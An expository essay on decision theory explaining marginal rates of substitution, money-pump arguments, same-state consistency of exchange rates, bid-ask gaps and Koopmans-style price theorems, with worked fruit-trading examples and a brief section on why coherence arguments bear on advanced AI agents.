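# Exchange rates that change with what one holds, and exchange rates that are inconsistent

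## Bundles, exchange rates and money pumps

In economics and decision theory, an exchange rate is the ratio at which someone is willing to swap one good for another. This ratio can change within a day. Suppose a woman has eleven apples and one orange in the morning, and gives four apples for a second orange. During the day she swaps three more apples for two more oranges, so by evening she has four of each fruit. Someone then offers her a fifth orange for one apple, and she refuses.

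In the morning she paid four apples for an orange, and in the evening she would give up an orange for two apples. A trader who could keep selling her an orange at the morning price and buying it back at the evening price would gain two apples each round, until she had nothing left. Some people who quote contradictory prices can lose their goods this way. Whether she would depends on whether she would pay four apples for an orange again after the first round, and the theory of consumer choice provides the concepts for working that out.

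### Holdings, utility and the marginal rate of substitution

A person's holdings are the amounts of every good she has at a given moment. Textbooks usually call such a list of amounts a bundle. The standard theory, as Oregon State University's *Preference and Indifference Curves* presents it, assumes that she can compare any two bundles, that she prefers more of a good to less, and that her preferences are transitive, meaning that if she prefers one bundle to a second, and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.

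A utility function expresses these preferences as numbers, with larger numbers for bundles she likes better. Only the order of the numbers matters. Bruneau and Mahoney explain in *Utility and Utility Functions* that a bundle with a utility of 20 is better than one with a utility of 10, but not twice as good, and that doubling every number would describe the same preferences. For someone who enjoys two kinds of fruit and likes variety, they suggest multiplying the two amounts together. With utility = apples × oranges, the woman starts the morning with a utility of 11 × 1 = 11. Trading four apples for an orange would raise it to 7 × 2 = 14, so she accepts. In the evening her utility is 4 × 4 = 16, and trading one apple for a fifth orange would lower it to 3 × 5 = 15, so she refuses. Her tastes are the same all day, and one utility function accounts for both answers.

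An indifference curve joins all the bundles that have the same utility, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. The curve through her morning holdings includes every bundle whose amounts multiply to 11, such as five and a half apples with two oranges. She would therefore have traded as many as five and a half apples for the second orange, and because she gave only four, the trade raised her utility.

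She would give up at most five and a half apples for a whole orange. For a tenth of an orange she would give up at most one apple, since 10 × 1.1 is also 11, and that is a rate of ten apples per orange. For a hundredth of an orange the rate is about 10.9 apples per orange, and it approaches 11 as the piece shrinks further. This limit is her marginal rate of substitution, the most of one good she would give up, per unit, for a very small amount of another, given what she now holds. When no trade size is stated, "exchange rate" means this limit.

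CORE Econ's *Indifference curves and the marginal rate of substitution* derives a quicker way of finding it. The marginal utility of a good is the rate at which utility rises as its amount grows and everything else stays fixed. For small changes in her holdings,

change in utility ≈ (marginal utility of apples × change in apples) + (marginal utility of oranges × change in oranges).

Utility does not change along an indifference curve, so the two terms on the right must cancel. The number of apples she gives up per orange gained therefore equals the marginal utility of oranges divided by the marginal utility of apples. When utility is apples × oranges, the marginal utility of oranges is the number of apples she has, and the marginal utility of apples is the number of oranges she has. With eleven apples and one orange, the ratio is 11 ÷ 1, or eleven apples per orange, the same limit as before.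 Doubling all the utility numbers would double both marginal utilities and leave their ratio unchanged, so the rate depends on her preferences, not on the arbitrary scale of the numbers.

The rate is specific to a point on an indifference curve. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Preferences and Utility Functions* (2023) notes that exactly one indifference curve passes through each bundle, and where that curve is smooth, it has one slope at that bundle. Bruneau and Mahoney give the example of goods that are useful only in fixed proportions, whose curves have a kink where no single rate exists.

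### Money pumps

Some preferences do not fit any utility function. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. A utility function would have to assign onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion, which is impossible.

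The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before the pineapple arrives, the waiter offers to replace it with onion at no charge, and the diner accepts. The waiter then offers to replace the onion with mushroom, also free, and the diner accepts that too. The diner is now back to a mushroom slice, with one penny less.

If a preference between toppings seems too weak to be worth a penny, Yudkowsky suggests imagining a stronger one. The penny can also stand for wasted time. The example leaves open which topping anyone ought to like best. There are six ways to rank three toppings without ties, and a diner who kept to any one of them would not pay to end up back with the topping they started with.

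A course of action is dominated when another available one gives at least as much of every good and more of at least one. The diner's course is dominated because turning down every offer would have left the diner with the same slice and the penny. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, defines dominance more broadly, saying that a dominated option is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

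The pizza offers also form a closed cycle, which is a sequence of trades that returns the agent to its starting state, apart from any loss, with nothing entering or leaving except through the trades. The state includes the agent's holdings and anything else that affects which trades it accepts. A money pump is a closed cycle in which the agent accepts every trade and ends with less of some good and no more of any other. The waiter can repeat the cycle because the diner has the mushroom pizza again and the same tastes.

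In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the victim pays at every step. A professor in 1955 prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, for the prestige, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. A dean offers to swap his full professorship for the assistant post, then that for the associate post, and then that for the full professorship, charging $20 each time. The professor accepts each offer and ends with his original contract and $60 less. The dean can charge for every swap because someone who strictly prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay something for it, however little.

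A professor who knew all the offers in advance could avoid this sequence. He would foresee that if he took the associate contract, he would then pay to get back the full professorship he started with. Since he prefers the assistant contract to the full professorship, he would keep the assistant contract.

Gustafsson replies with a different set of offers. The dean first asks for a small fee to leave the full professorship in place. If the professor declines, the dean will offer the associate contract, and if he declines that, the assistant contract. The professor reasons backwards. He would take the assistant contract if it were offered, so he would accept the associate contract to avoid ending up with it. But he prefers the full professorship to the associate contract, even after the fee, so he pays at once. Had he refused all three offers, he would have kept the full professorship without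 paying.

### Why the question arises for AI systems

Money-pump arguments are now part of the debate about how advanced AI systems will behave. Thornley summarises the usual reasoning before disputing its first premise, which is that certain theorems show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can describe it as maximising expected utility (the probability-weighted average utility of the possible outcomes). The second premise is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies. The conclusion is that these agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

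Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that competition may over time favour agents that behave as though they had a single objective, even if nobody designed them with a utility function in mind. An agent with circular preferences pays for trades that bring it back to where it started, and so ends up poorer. Yudkowsky extends the reasoning from pizza to fruit trades and a hospital's budget, where the question is whether an agent's exchange rates are consistent.

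Researchers have also begun to estimate the exchange rates of existing systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. In triples of outcomes that they sampled, circular preferences like the diner's became rarer as models grew, and turned up less than 1% of the time in the largest. To obtain exchange rates, they used outcomes of the form "N units of X" and fitted a curve to each good:

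utility of N units = *a* ln N + *b*,

where ln is the natural logarithm and the constants *a* and *b* depend on the good. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

On a curve of this shape, each further unit adds less utility than the one before, as in the fruit example when we take the logarithm of apples × oranges. The ratio at which amounts of two goods match in utility usually depends on the amounts, and is constant only if the two curves have the same *a*. An agent may therefore quote ten to one for small quantities and a different ratio for large ones without contradicting itself.

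### Different holdings and the same holdings

An agent's exchange rates may change with what it holds, but its rates at any one set of holdings must be consistent with each other. If, at her current holdings, the woman values an orange at four apples and also at two pears, then she must value a pear at two apples. If she would instead give three apples for a pear, a trader dealing in small enough amounts could sell her pears for apples, buy the pears back with oranges, and buy the oranges back with apples, leaving her with fewer apples than she started with.

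The trader from the opening example has no such contradiction to exploit. Suppose he buys an orange from her in the evening for two apples. She then has six apples and three oranges, a utility of 18. She would refuse to buy the orange back for four apples, because that would leave her with two apples and four oranges, a utility of 8. To bring her back to a single orange, as in the morning, he would have to leave her with at least eighteen apples, because she accepts no trade that lowers her utility. That is seven more apples than she started with, so he would lose apples.

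Economists used exchange rates that change with holdings before they had the idea of utility maximisation. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, reconstructs the older theory, in which a consumer has a "subjective exchange ratio" that depends on what she currently owns. Each trade changes her ratio, and she keeps trading until it equals the ratio of market prices. If her ratio never changed, she would keep trading at any price she had once found attractive until she ran out of the good she was giving up.

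An agent is safe from money pumps only if its exchange rates are consistent with one another at each set of holdings. Hosoya's results show that this consistency is also sufficient when there are two goods, but that with three or more, ruling out a losing cycle requires a strong additional condition.

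## Exchange rates quoted at a single moment

Same-state consistency requires that an agent's exchange rates at one set of holdings multiply to one around any circle of goods. For example, if an orange is worth two apples to someone, and an apple is worth two plums, then an orange must be worth four plums. The rates around the circle are then two apples per orange, two plums per apple, and a quarter of an orange per plum, and 2 × 2 × ¼ = 1.

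An agent with a smooth utility function meets the requirement automatically. Its exchange rates are ratios of marginal utilities, and when we multiply them around a circle, every marginal utility appears once on the top and once on the bottom, so they all cancel. The older theory that Hosoya reconstructs gives the same result without a utility function. Its rates are ratios of the subjective values that a consumer attaches to the goods, and these also cancel as long as each good has a single value at any one moment.

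The reverse also holds. Ellerman (1990), in *An Arbitrage Interpretation of Classical Optimization*, sets out a theorem that he names after the economist Cournot and the physicist Kirchhoff, whose law for voltages around an electrical circuit has the same form. If the rates around every circle multiply to one, then there is a list of prices, one per good, whose ratios give all the rates. The route from one good to another also makes no difference, so trading oranges for apples and then apples for plums yields as many plums as trading oranges for plums directly.

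### How many rates are free

Cournot (1838) derived the rule for money in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. In his example, merchants send funds between cities by buying drafts, which are orders for payment in another city. If a direct draft costs more than going through a third city, merchants will go through the third city. Cournot concluded that each direct rate must equal the product of the two indirect ones, and that banking transactions continually tend to restore this equality when it fails. He added that actual rates do not follow the rule exactly.

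He also gave a geometrical picture of it, in which the distance between any two cities is the logarithm of the exchange rate between them, and all the cities lie on one straight line. Fruit can be placed on a line in the same way. With logarithms to base 2, a plum can be at 0, an apple at 1 and an orange at 2. If someone values an orange at three plums instead of four, the orange must be about 1.58 from the plum, while the apple must still be 1 from each. Three points on a line can't have these distances.

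It follows that a few of an agent's exchange rates determine the rest. Ten goods make 45 pairs, but the nine rates between one good and each of the others determine the remaining 36. Palasek (2014), in *Arbitrage-free exchange rate ensembles over a general trade network*, proves this for any number of goods, *n*. If we fix the price of every other good in plums, for example, the rate between oranges and apples has to be the plum price of an orange divided by the plum price of an apple. Any positive plum prices are consistent, because each price cancels when we multiply the rates around a circle. So *n* − 1 rates can be chosen freely, and fixing fewer would leave some rate undetermined. Palasek shows that the number is the same when some pairs of goods never trade directly, provided a chain of trades connects every good to every other.

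For ten goods, this leaves 36 rates that an agent could get wrong. Checking the 36 triangles that include plums is enough, because if all of those are consistent, every longer circle is too. An agent who prices everything in plums and works out the other rates by division cannot get any of them wrong.

Ellerman uses the same idea to explain what it means to allocate a budget well. Suppose that in a hospital, one of Yudkowsky's examples, one ward saves another life for every extra $50,000 while a second ward needs $100,000. Moving $100,000 from the second ward to the first would lose one life and save two. The hospital runs out of such improvements only when an extra dollar does equally much good in every ward. In calculus, this is the first-order condition for a constrained maximum, and the common rate is the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much an extra unit of the resource adds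 to whatever the agent is maximising. The common rate may change with the budget. With a larger budget, the hospital might spend $200,000 to save one more life, but that rate would have to apply in every ward.

### A losing circle

Consider a fruit seller who values an orange at two apples and an apple at two plums, but values an orange at only three plums. A trader buys a small amount *e* of oranges from him for plums, sells him apples to get the plums back, and then sells him oranges to get the apples back. What the seller has in place of his oranges changes as follows:

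*e* oranges → 3*e* plums → 1.5*e* apples → 0.75*e* oranges.

He has lost a quarter of the oranges he put in, and the trader has gained them. Both hold as many plums and apples as before.

At exactly these rates the seller would be indifferent to each swap, and might refuse. The trader can make every swap attractive by giving slightly more than the seller's rate. If he gives 1% more each time, the seller gets back 0.75 × 1.01³, or about 0.77 of an orange for each one he gave up. The trader could give almost 10% more each time before his profit disappeared. In Hosoya's theory, a consumer considers a trade an improvement if it is small enough and what he receives is worth more, at his present values, than what he gives up. All three swaps meet that test when the seller considers each one separately.

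In the opposite direction, the seller would turn *e* oranges into 2*e* apples, then 4*e* plums, then 1.33*e* oranges, and come out ahead. No trader who knew the seller's rates would offer him those trades. But Ellerman points out that when the product of the rates is below one in one direction, it is above one in the other, so a profitable direction exists whenever the product differs from one. If the seller had valued an orange at five plums instead of three, the trader would have gone round the other way.

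None of the seller's three rates is wrong by itself. He could make them consistent by valuing an orange at four plums, an apple at one and a half plums, or an orange at one and a half apples. Same-state consistency does not determine which he should choose.

The three rates also have to belong to the same person. A trader could make the same profit from three people who each had one of these rates, but none of them would have contradicted themselves or lost anything by their own standards. The profit would come from differences in their tastes or holdings. Palasek's argument for consistent rates across a whole market assumes that all investors have the same preferences, which he considers plausible for currencies but implausible for most other goods.

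### The size of the trades

The arithmetic above used the seller's starting rates, but each swap slightly changes his holdings, and so his rates. Someone might object that the rates will have shifted by the time the trader completes the circle, so the loss may not occur.

If the trades are small enough, it does occur. Suppose that the rates shift against the trader, and quickly. For every orange that the seller gives up at the start, he demands 10% more in each of the three swaps. To be generous to the objection, let the whole shift take effect before the first swap. For *e* oranges the seller then gets back

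0.75*e* × (1 + 0.1*e*)³ = 0.75*e* + 0.225*e*² + smaller terms,

and so he loses about 0.25*e* − 0.225*e*². Halving the size of the trades halves the first term but divides the second by four.

| Oranges given up | Oranges returned | Seller's loss | Loss per orange given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.592 | none (gains 0.592) | none |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.434 | 0.066 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.0773 | 0.0227 | 0.23 |
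| 0.01 | 0.00752 | 0.00248 | 0.25 |

A trader who started with two oranges would lose on the trades, but one who started with a tenth of an orange would gain almost the full 25% implied by the original rates. If the rates shifted ten times as fast, the trader would have to use smaller amounts but could still gain. This assumes only that rates change smoothly, so that a small change in holdings produces a roughly proportional change in the rates.

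The same calculation gives the most profitable trade size, which in this example is about half an orange. Larger trades move the rates too far, and smaller ones earn a higher rate of return but a smaller total profit. A similar calculation applies to automated market makers (AMMs), a type of cryptocurrency exchange. An AMM is a pool of two tokens that trades with anyone at a rate set by a formula, and the rate moves as the pool's holdings change. *A theoretical framework for fees in AMMs* (2024) considers an arbitrageur who finds a token cheaper in such a pool than on an ordinary exchange, and derives the most profitable trade size.

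Whether any trade is worthwhile depends only on the rates at the start. *The Adoption of Blockchain-based Decentralized Exchanges* (2021) models an investor who can exchange tokens with a pool for a fee. If the fee is at least as large as the benefit of exchanging a vanishingly small amount, the best trade size is zero. Otherwise, the investor trades until the marginal benefit falls to the marginal cost.

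In practice, goods may not come in small enough pieces. If our fruit seller dealt only in whole crates, and a crate was a large part of his stock, his inconsistency might be impossible to exploit. How small the pieces must be depends on how quickly his rates change as his holdings change. A wholesaler with thousands of oranges can trade a whole one, and his rates will barely change.

### Separate buying and selling rates

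So far each pair of goods has had one rate, at which the agent would trade in either direction. Many people and all currency dealers have two rates, a lower one for buying and a higher one for selling. If a dealer gives 1.8 apples for an orange and sells oranges for 2.2 apples each, this difference alone cannot make him lose, because anyone who sells him an orange and buys it back ends up 0.4 apples worse off.

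Kováčová, Menz and Patel (2025), in *Non-conservative optimal transport*, work out what consistency requires in this case. Each ordered pair of goods has a rate, which is the amount of the second good that one unit of the first can buy. Nobody can profit from the quoted prices if the rates around every circle, in both directions, multiply to one or less, so the condition is now an inequality rather than an equality. They also prove that this condition holds exactly when there is a single list of values, one per good, such that the ratio of any two values falls between the corresponding buying and selling prices.

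The fruit seller can use this to protect himself. At his original rates, a trader could exchange three plums for an orange, the orange for two apples, and the apples for four plums. If the seller hands over 10% less in every trade, the three plums buy 0.9 of an orange, which buys 1.62 apples, which buy 2.92 plums, so the trader loses a little. A 5% reduction would not be enough, because the trader would end with about 3.4 plums.

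With the 10% reduction, the seller pays 1.8 apples for an orange and charges 2.22. He pays 1.8 plums for an apple and charges 2.22, and he pays 2.7 plums for an orange and charges 3.33. If a plum is worth 1, an apple 1.8 and an orange 3.3, all the ratios fall within these limits. With the 5% reduction, no set of values fits all his prices. He would pay 1.9 apples for an orange and 1.9 plums for an apple, which implies that an orange is worth at least 3.61 plums, yet he would sell one for 3.16.

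A wide enough gap between buying and selling prices can protect an agent from arbitrage even when its midpoint rates are inconsistent. An automated pool gets similar protection from its fee. *A theoretical framework for fees in AMMs* calculates that, with the best fee, the pool keeps two-thirds of the gain from an arbitrage and the arbitrageur gets one-third.

When every good trades only against a single currency, the condition is simply that the agent must not pay more for anything than it charges for the same thing, as Kováčová and colleagues note. Where goods also trade directly with each other, the Bellman–Ford algorithm can search for a profitable circle without listing every circle. Their model covers a single moment and assumes that trading does not affect prices. They consider this reasonable only for small portfolios, for the same reason that the fruit trader had to keep his trades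 small.

An agent can have different buying and selling prices for the same thing without having confused preferences. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, Morris (1997) models two people who may bet with each other on an event about which each has private information. Both maximise expected utility, yet each has separate buying and selling prices for the same bet, because each knows that the bet will go ahead only if the other person also wants it, and that the other person may know something they don't.

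### Passing up a sure gain

A gap between an agent's buying and selling rates can protect it from a money pump, but it can also cause the agent to refuse offers that would together leave it better off. Suppose a cook will sell a mushroom for no less than 1.2 peppers and buy one for no more than 0.4. She refuses one person's offer of a pepper for a mushroom, and another's offer of two mushrooms for a pepper, which is half a pepper each. Accepting both offers would have left her with the same number of peppers and one more mushroom, so refusing both was a dominated choice.

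In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Nate Soares reconstructs an argument he had with Wentworth, a fellow AI alignment researcher, about this distinction. Wentworth argues that anyone who won't give up one mushroom for one pepper should be willing to give up one pepper for two mushrooms, because making both trades leaves them one mushroom ahead of someone who rejects both. He presents this rule as the step from an agent whose resources nobody can pump away to an agent with a utility function.

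The rule is correct when the trades are small and the agent has a single rate. An agent who refuses to give up a mushroom for a pepper must value a mushroom at one pepper or more. Two mushrooms are then worth at least two peppers, so giving one pepper for them is a good trade. With larger trades, even an agent with an ordinary utility function can break the rule.

Suppose the cook has *p* peppers and *m* mushrooms, and her utility is *pm* ÷ (*p* + *m*). With two of each, her utility is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. If she trades a mushroom for a pepper, she has three peppers and one mushroom, and a utility of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. If she instead trades a pepper for two mushrooms, she has one pepper and four mushrooms, and a utility of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. She is right to refuse either offer if it is the only one she will get. But making both trades would leave her with two peppers and three mushrooms, and a utility of 6 ÷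 5 = 1.2.

The trouble is that one pepper is half of her peppers. If she had 200 of each, her utility would be 100. She would refuse to give a mushroom for a pepper, because that would reduce her utility slightly, to 99.998. She would agree to give a pepper for two mushrooms, in line with the rule, because that would raise it to about 100.24. When she has equal numbers of both, she accepts two mushrooms for a pepper if she has more than four of each, and refuses if she has fewer.

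Her marginal rate of substitution is one pepper per mushroom in both cases. For whole mushrooms, however, her buying and selling rates differ. With two of each, she would give at most half a pepper for a third mushroom, but no number of peppers would persuade her to part with one of her two, because with only one mushroom her utility would always be below 1. A wide gap between her rates for whole units therefore does not show that her preferences are inconsistent, since same-state consistency applies to the rates for very small amounts.

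She could still get the extra mushroom if she knew that both offers were coming. She would foresee that after trading a mushroom for a pepper, she would want to trade a pepper for two mushrooms, since that would raise her utility from 0.75 to 1.2. Because 1.2 is more than the 1 she started with, she would make the first trade, even though it leaves her worse off until the second.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues against the view that unspecific evidence can justify giving a claim a range of probabilities rather than a single number. He describes two bets on the same claim. Bet A costs you $10 if the claim is true and wins you $15 if it is false. Bet B wins you $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

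An agent with a single probability will always want at least one of the bets, since bet A has a positive expected value if the probability is below 60% and bet B does if it is above 40%. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, considers an agent whose probability spans the range from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $5 on average at 80%, and bet B loses $7.50 on average at 10%. An agent who judged each bet by its worst expected value would turn down both, and so miss the $5 guaranteed by taking them together.

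In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In an erratum, Elga concedes that his argument fails against one decision rule. An agent that maximises its worst expected value and foresees both offers will realise that if it accepts bet A it will also accept bet B, for a sure gain, and that if it refuses A it will refuse B. It therefore accepts both, and like the cook avoids a bad outcome by looking ahead.

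Soares and Wentworth agree that an agent can be safe from money pumps and still miss sure gains, but they disagree about how much this matters. Wentworth argues that competition makes money pumps rare among systems that control valuable resources, but that there is no comparable pressure on them to take every sure gain. His main example is a market of two traders whose joint response to an offer depends on which of them owns what. Soares answers that traders who really wanted more goods would find a way to take a sure gain and share it, and he expects very powerful AI systems to take such gains. He grants that many existing optimisers are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps.

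In a later comment, Wentworth accepts Soares's argument for markets of highly intelligent agents, and infers that people could probably make a lot of money in real markets from contracts that let traders share such gains. He is unsure how far the argument extends to less capable agents. He also doubts that an intelligence that began as a market of weak agents would necessarily rebuild itself, as it became more capable, into one that takes every sure gain.

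## Rates that change as holdings change

Same-state consistency concerns the rates that an agent has at one set of holdings. It leaves open what those rates should be after a trade. Suppose that a woman whose utility is apples × oranges has eight apples and one orange, written (8,1). She would trade at most four apples for a second orange, which would take her to (4,2), and then at most two apples for two more oranges, which would take her to (2,4). Her utility is 8 at all three points, but the number of apples she gives up per orange falls from four in the first trade to one in the second.

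She would reverse both swaps on the same terms. From (2,4) she would sell two oranges for two apples, which would take her to (4,2). From there she would sell one orange for four apples, which would bring her back to (8,1) with nothing lost. She would also go back in a single step, selling three oranges for six apples, at two apples per orange.

As in the opening example, no trader can profit by selling oranges to her for four apples each and buying them back for one, because the only oranges she will sell for one apple are the two she bought at that price.

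| Holdings (apples, oranges) | Utility | Marginal rate of substitution (apples per orange) |
|---|---|---|
| (8,1) | 8 | 8 |
| (4,2) | 8 | 2 |
| (2,4) | 8 | ½ |

The rate for each whole swap lies between the marginal rates before and after it. With this utility function, it is their geometric mean, so the rate is √(8 × 2) = 4 apples per orange for the first swap and √(2 × ½) = 1 for the second.

Economists call this pattern a diminishing marginal rate of substitution. As the woman moves along an indifference curve towards more oranges, each further orange is worth fewer apples to her. This differs from diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further orange adds less utility than the one before. As long as she has four apples, every extra orange adds exactly 4 to her utility, so her marginal utility from oranges does not diminish. Her rate falls because she gives up apples to get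 oranges, so each swap leaves her with more oranges and fewer apples. If we took the logarithm of her utility, each extra orange would add less than the last, but she would make all the same swaps.

Rates can be consistent without diminishing. A collector who likes to specialise might have a utility of apples² + oranges². The bundles (8,1), (7,4), (4,7) and (1,8) all give him a utility of 65. Moving through them in order, he would give up a third of an apple per orange, then one apple, then three. His rate rises as he gets more oranges, and he too can reverse these trades without losing anything.

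### Alice's three trades

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes a series of fruit trades that does end in a loss. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. Her holdings of apples and oranges go from (8,1) to (0,3), (2,2) and finally (5,1). Refusing every trade would have left her with three more apples and the same number of oranges, so her course of action is dominated.

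Yudkowsky connects this loss with the fact that no single relative value of apples and oranges fits all her trades. She bought oranges at four apples each, then sold some at two apples each and others at three. An orange with a fixed value would have to be worth at least four apples to justify the purchase and at most two to justify the first sale.

The varying rates alone don't show that she made a mistake. Someone whose utility is the number of apples times the number of oranges can trade at the same three rates, in the same order, and do as well as the offers allow. Suppose this person starts with thirty apples and one orange, and is offered a crate of six oranges for 24 apples, all or nothing. She accepts, which raises her utility from 30 to 42 and leaves her with six apples and seven oranges. She then sells one orange for two apples, raising her utility to 48, and another for three apples,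 raising it to 55. She ends with eleven apples and five oranges. She would have made the same choices if she had known about all three offers at the start, since the best alternative, skipping the sale for two apples, gives a utility of 54.

Alice bought two oranges and sold two, so she ended with one orange, as she had started, but three fewer apples. No utility function that increases with both fruits can make all three of her trades acceptable, because it would have to assign at least as much utility to five apples and one orange as to eight apples and one orange.

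Her loss shows that at least one of the trades was a mistake, but not which one. If her utility is apples × oranges, it goes from 8 to 0, then to 4 and to 5. The first trade was the mistake, because it left her without any apples, and the other two partly repaired the damage. But suppose that she cares less about having many apples, and that her utility is

apples ÷ (apples + 1) + oranges ÷ 2.

With these tastes, the value of her holdings rises from 1.39 to 1.5, then to 1.67, and then falls to 1.33, so the first two trades were improvements and the third was the mistake. It was sensible to pay four apples per orange and then sell an orange for two apples, because a few apples are worth much more to her than none, while the last few of eight add little.

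The verdict also depends on the assumption that Alice wants fruit. A reader commenting on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that every trade she makes is sensible if each apple is worth −2 to her and each orange −7. The total value of her holdings then rises from −23 to −21, −18 and −17 as she gets rid of fruit at fixed relative values. Yudkowsky states the assumption himself, since he calls her strategy worse only if apples have some positive value to her.

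### Fixed values for a known set of offers

Yudkowsky claims more generally that, for any number of fruits, if no set of relative values fits an agent's trades, some other strategy would have left the agent with more fruit. In his example of values that do fit, an orange is worth two apples, a strawberry a tenth of an apple and a plum half an apple, so Alice should trade four strawberries for a plum but not forty strawberries for an orange and an apple.

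If fixed values had to describe everything Alice wants, they would be very restrictive, because all her indifference curves would have to be straight lines. The woman who moved from (8,1) to (2,4) has no fixed values, yet nobody can exploit her.

But the claim is right in one sense. Suppose an agent knows all the offers before choosing, can accept any fraction of each one, and settles all the trades together at the end. If no other combination of the offers would give her a bundle that dominates her final one, then some list of positive prices fits all her choices. At those prices, she fully accepts every offer in which she gains more value than she gives up, refuses every offer in which she gives up more than she gains, and breaks even on any offer she accepts in part.

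Yudkowsky says that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, rather than proofs. Economists already had a theorem for this claim. Koopmans (1951), in *Efficient Allocation of Resources*, presents a version for production, where the choices are "activities" that turn some goods into others in fixed proportions, at any scale. A trade offer is such an activity, except that it has a maximum size. We can model the maximum by treating the right to accept the offer as another input in limited supply.

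The proof is easiest to see with two goods, on a graph with oranges on the horizontal axis and apples on the vertical axis. The bundles that the agent could reach by accepting some fraction of each offer form a shape with straight sides. The bundles that would dominate her final one lie above it, to the right of it, or both. Because her final bundle is undominated, she can reach none of these, so the two sets do not overlap. Both sets are convex, which means that a straight line between any two points of a set stays inside that set. Two convex sets that do not overlap can always be separated by a straight line.

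The separating line slopes downward through the final bundle. Its slope is a price, in apples per orange. Every reachable bundle lies on or below the line, so none is worth more than the final bundle at that price. With three goods the line becomes a plane, and the same argument works with more goods.

Conversely, if a bundle has the highest value of all reachable bundles at some positive prices, no other reachable bundle dominates it, because a bundle with more of one good and no less of any other would be worth more.

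The proof needs the straight sides to ensure that every price is above zero. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies the same geometry with people's utilities in place of amounts of goods. It shows that an undominated point always maximises some weighted sum, but that some of the weights may have to be zero when the set has curved sides. Suppose the reachable bundles fill a quarter of a circle, so that apples² + oranges² is at most 100. Ten oranges and no apples is undominated, but it has the highest value only if the price of apples is zero. At any positive price, however low, giving up a tiny amount of orange would gain enough apple to raise the value of the bundle. The paper proves that positive weights always exist when the sides are straight, as they are when an agent can accept any fraction of each offer.

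### The prices belong to the final bundle

Suppose now that Alice's utility is apples × oranges, that she has eight apples and one orange, and that she knows of two offers. She can buy up to one orange at a rate of three apples, and up to one more at a rate of two. The cheaper offer takes her to (6,2), with a utility of 12. If she then accepted a fraction *t* of the dearer one, her utility would be

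(6 − 3*t*) × (2 + *t*) = 12 − 3*t*²,

which is highest when *t* is zero. She therefore takes the cheaper offer in full and leaves the other.

Any fixed price from two to three apples per orange fits her choices. Her marginal rate of substitution at (6,2) is three apples per orange, which is within that range. At (8,1) it is eight, but a fixed price of eight doesn't fit her choices, because at that price she would have taken both offers.

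If she started with twenty apples and one orange, she would accept both offers, since her utility would rise from 20 to 36 and then to 45. Only a price of three or more would fit these choices, and her marginal rate at the end would be five. The offers and her tastes are the same in both cases, but the price differs because she ends up with a different bundle. A single set of values fits all the trades on one menu, but a different set may fit the next.

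Koopmans explains why the exchange rate may be a range instead of a single number. The frontier of undominated points consists of flat pieces. Partway along a piece, the rate is a single number, but where two pieces meet, the rate for getting more of a good differs from the rate for getting less. At (6,2), Alice would have to give up three apples to get another orange, but would get back only two by giving up the orange she bought.

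He also gives a test for whether a price fits. Suppose a market opens in which Alice can trade any amount of fruit at that price. The price fits if she can't use the market to get more of one fruit without ending up with less of the other. At 2.5 apples per orange, she can't. At 4, she could buy an orange through the offer she refused, sell it in the market and keep an extra apple. At 1.5, she could cancel her purchase, buy the orange in the market instead and save half an apple.

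These prices can exist without a market. In one of Koopmans's examples, an efficient plan for routing empty railway cars implies a price for an empty car in one city relative to another, though nobody quotes such a price. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* (2019) describes a related result in finance, where the weights are on possible outcomes instead of goods. Either someone can make a riskless profit from a set of asset prices, or a single set of weights accounts for all of them. As with goods, more than one set may fit.

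### Offers that cannot be divided

The single-price result can fail when offers are all-or-nothing. Suppose a woman can choose one of three baskets, which contain ten apples, ten oranges, or four of each. If her utility is apples × oranges, she chooses the mixed basket. Neither of the others dominates it, but no prices make it the most valuable. At equal prices, it is worth eight fruits and each of the others is worth ten. At unequal prices, the basket of the more expensive fruit is worth even more relative to it. If she could take half of each of the other baskets, she would have five apples and five oranges, which dominates four of each.

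The woman who bought the crate of six oranges was in a similar position. If she could have bought part of it, she could have taken four oranges for sixteen apples, sold none, and had fourteen apples and five oranges, three more apples than she ended up with. Buying oranges for four apples each and selling them for two made sense only because she couldn't buy part of the crate.

Yudkowsky acknowledges this limitation in his example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible and values all lives equally. Yudkowsky argues that if Robert succeeds, we can describe him as paying up to some consistent number of dollars per life. But if Robert's budget is $100 million, he cannot take an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, even though it costs only $2,000 per life.

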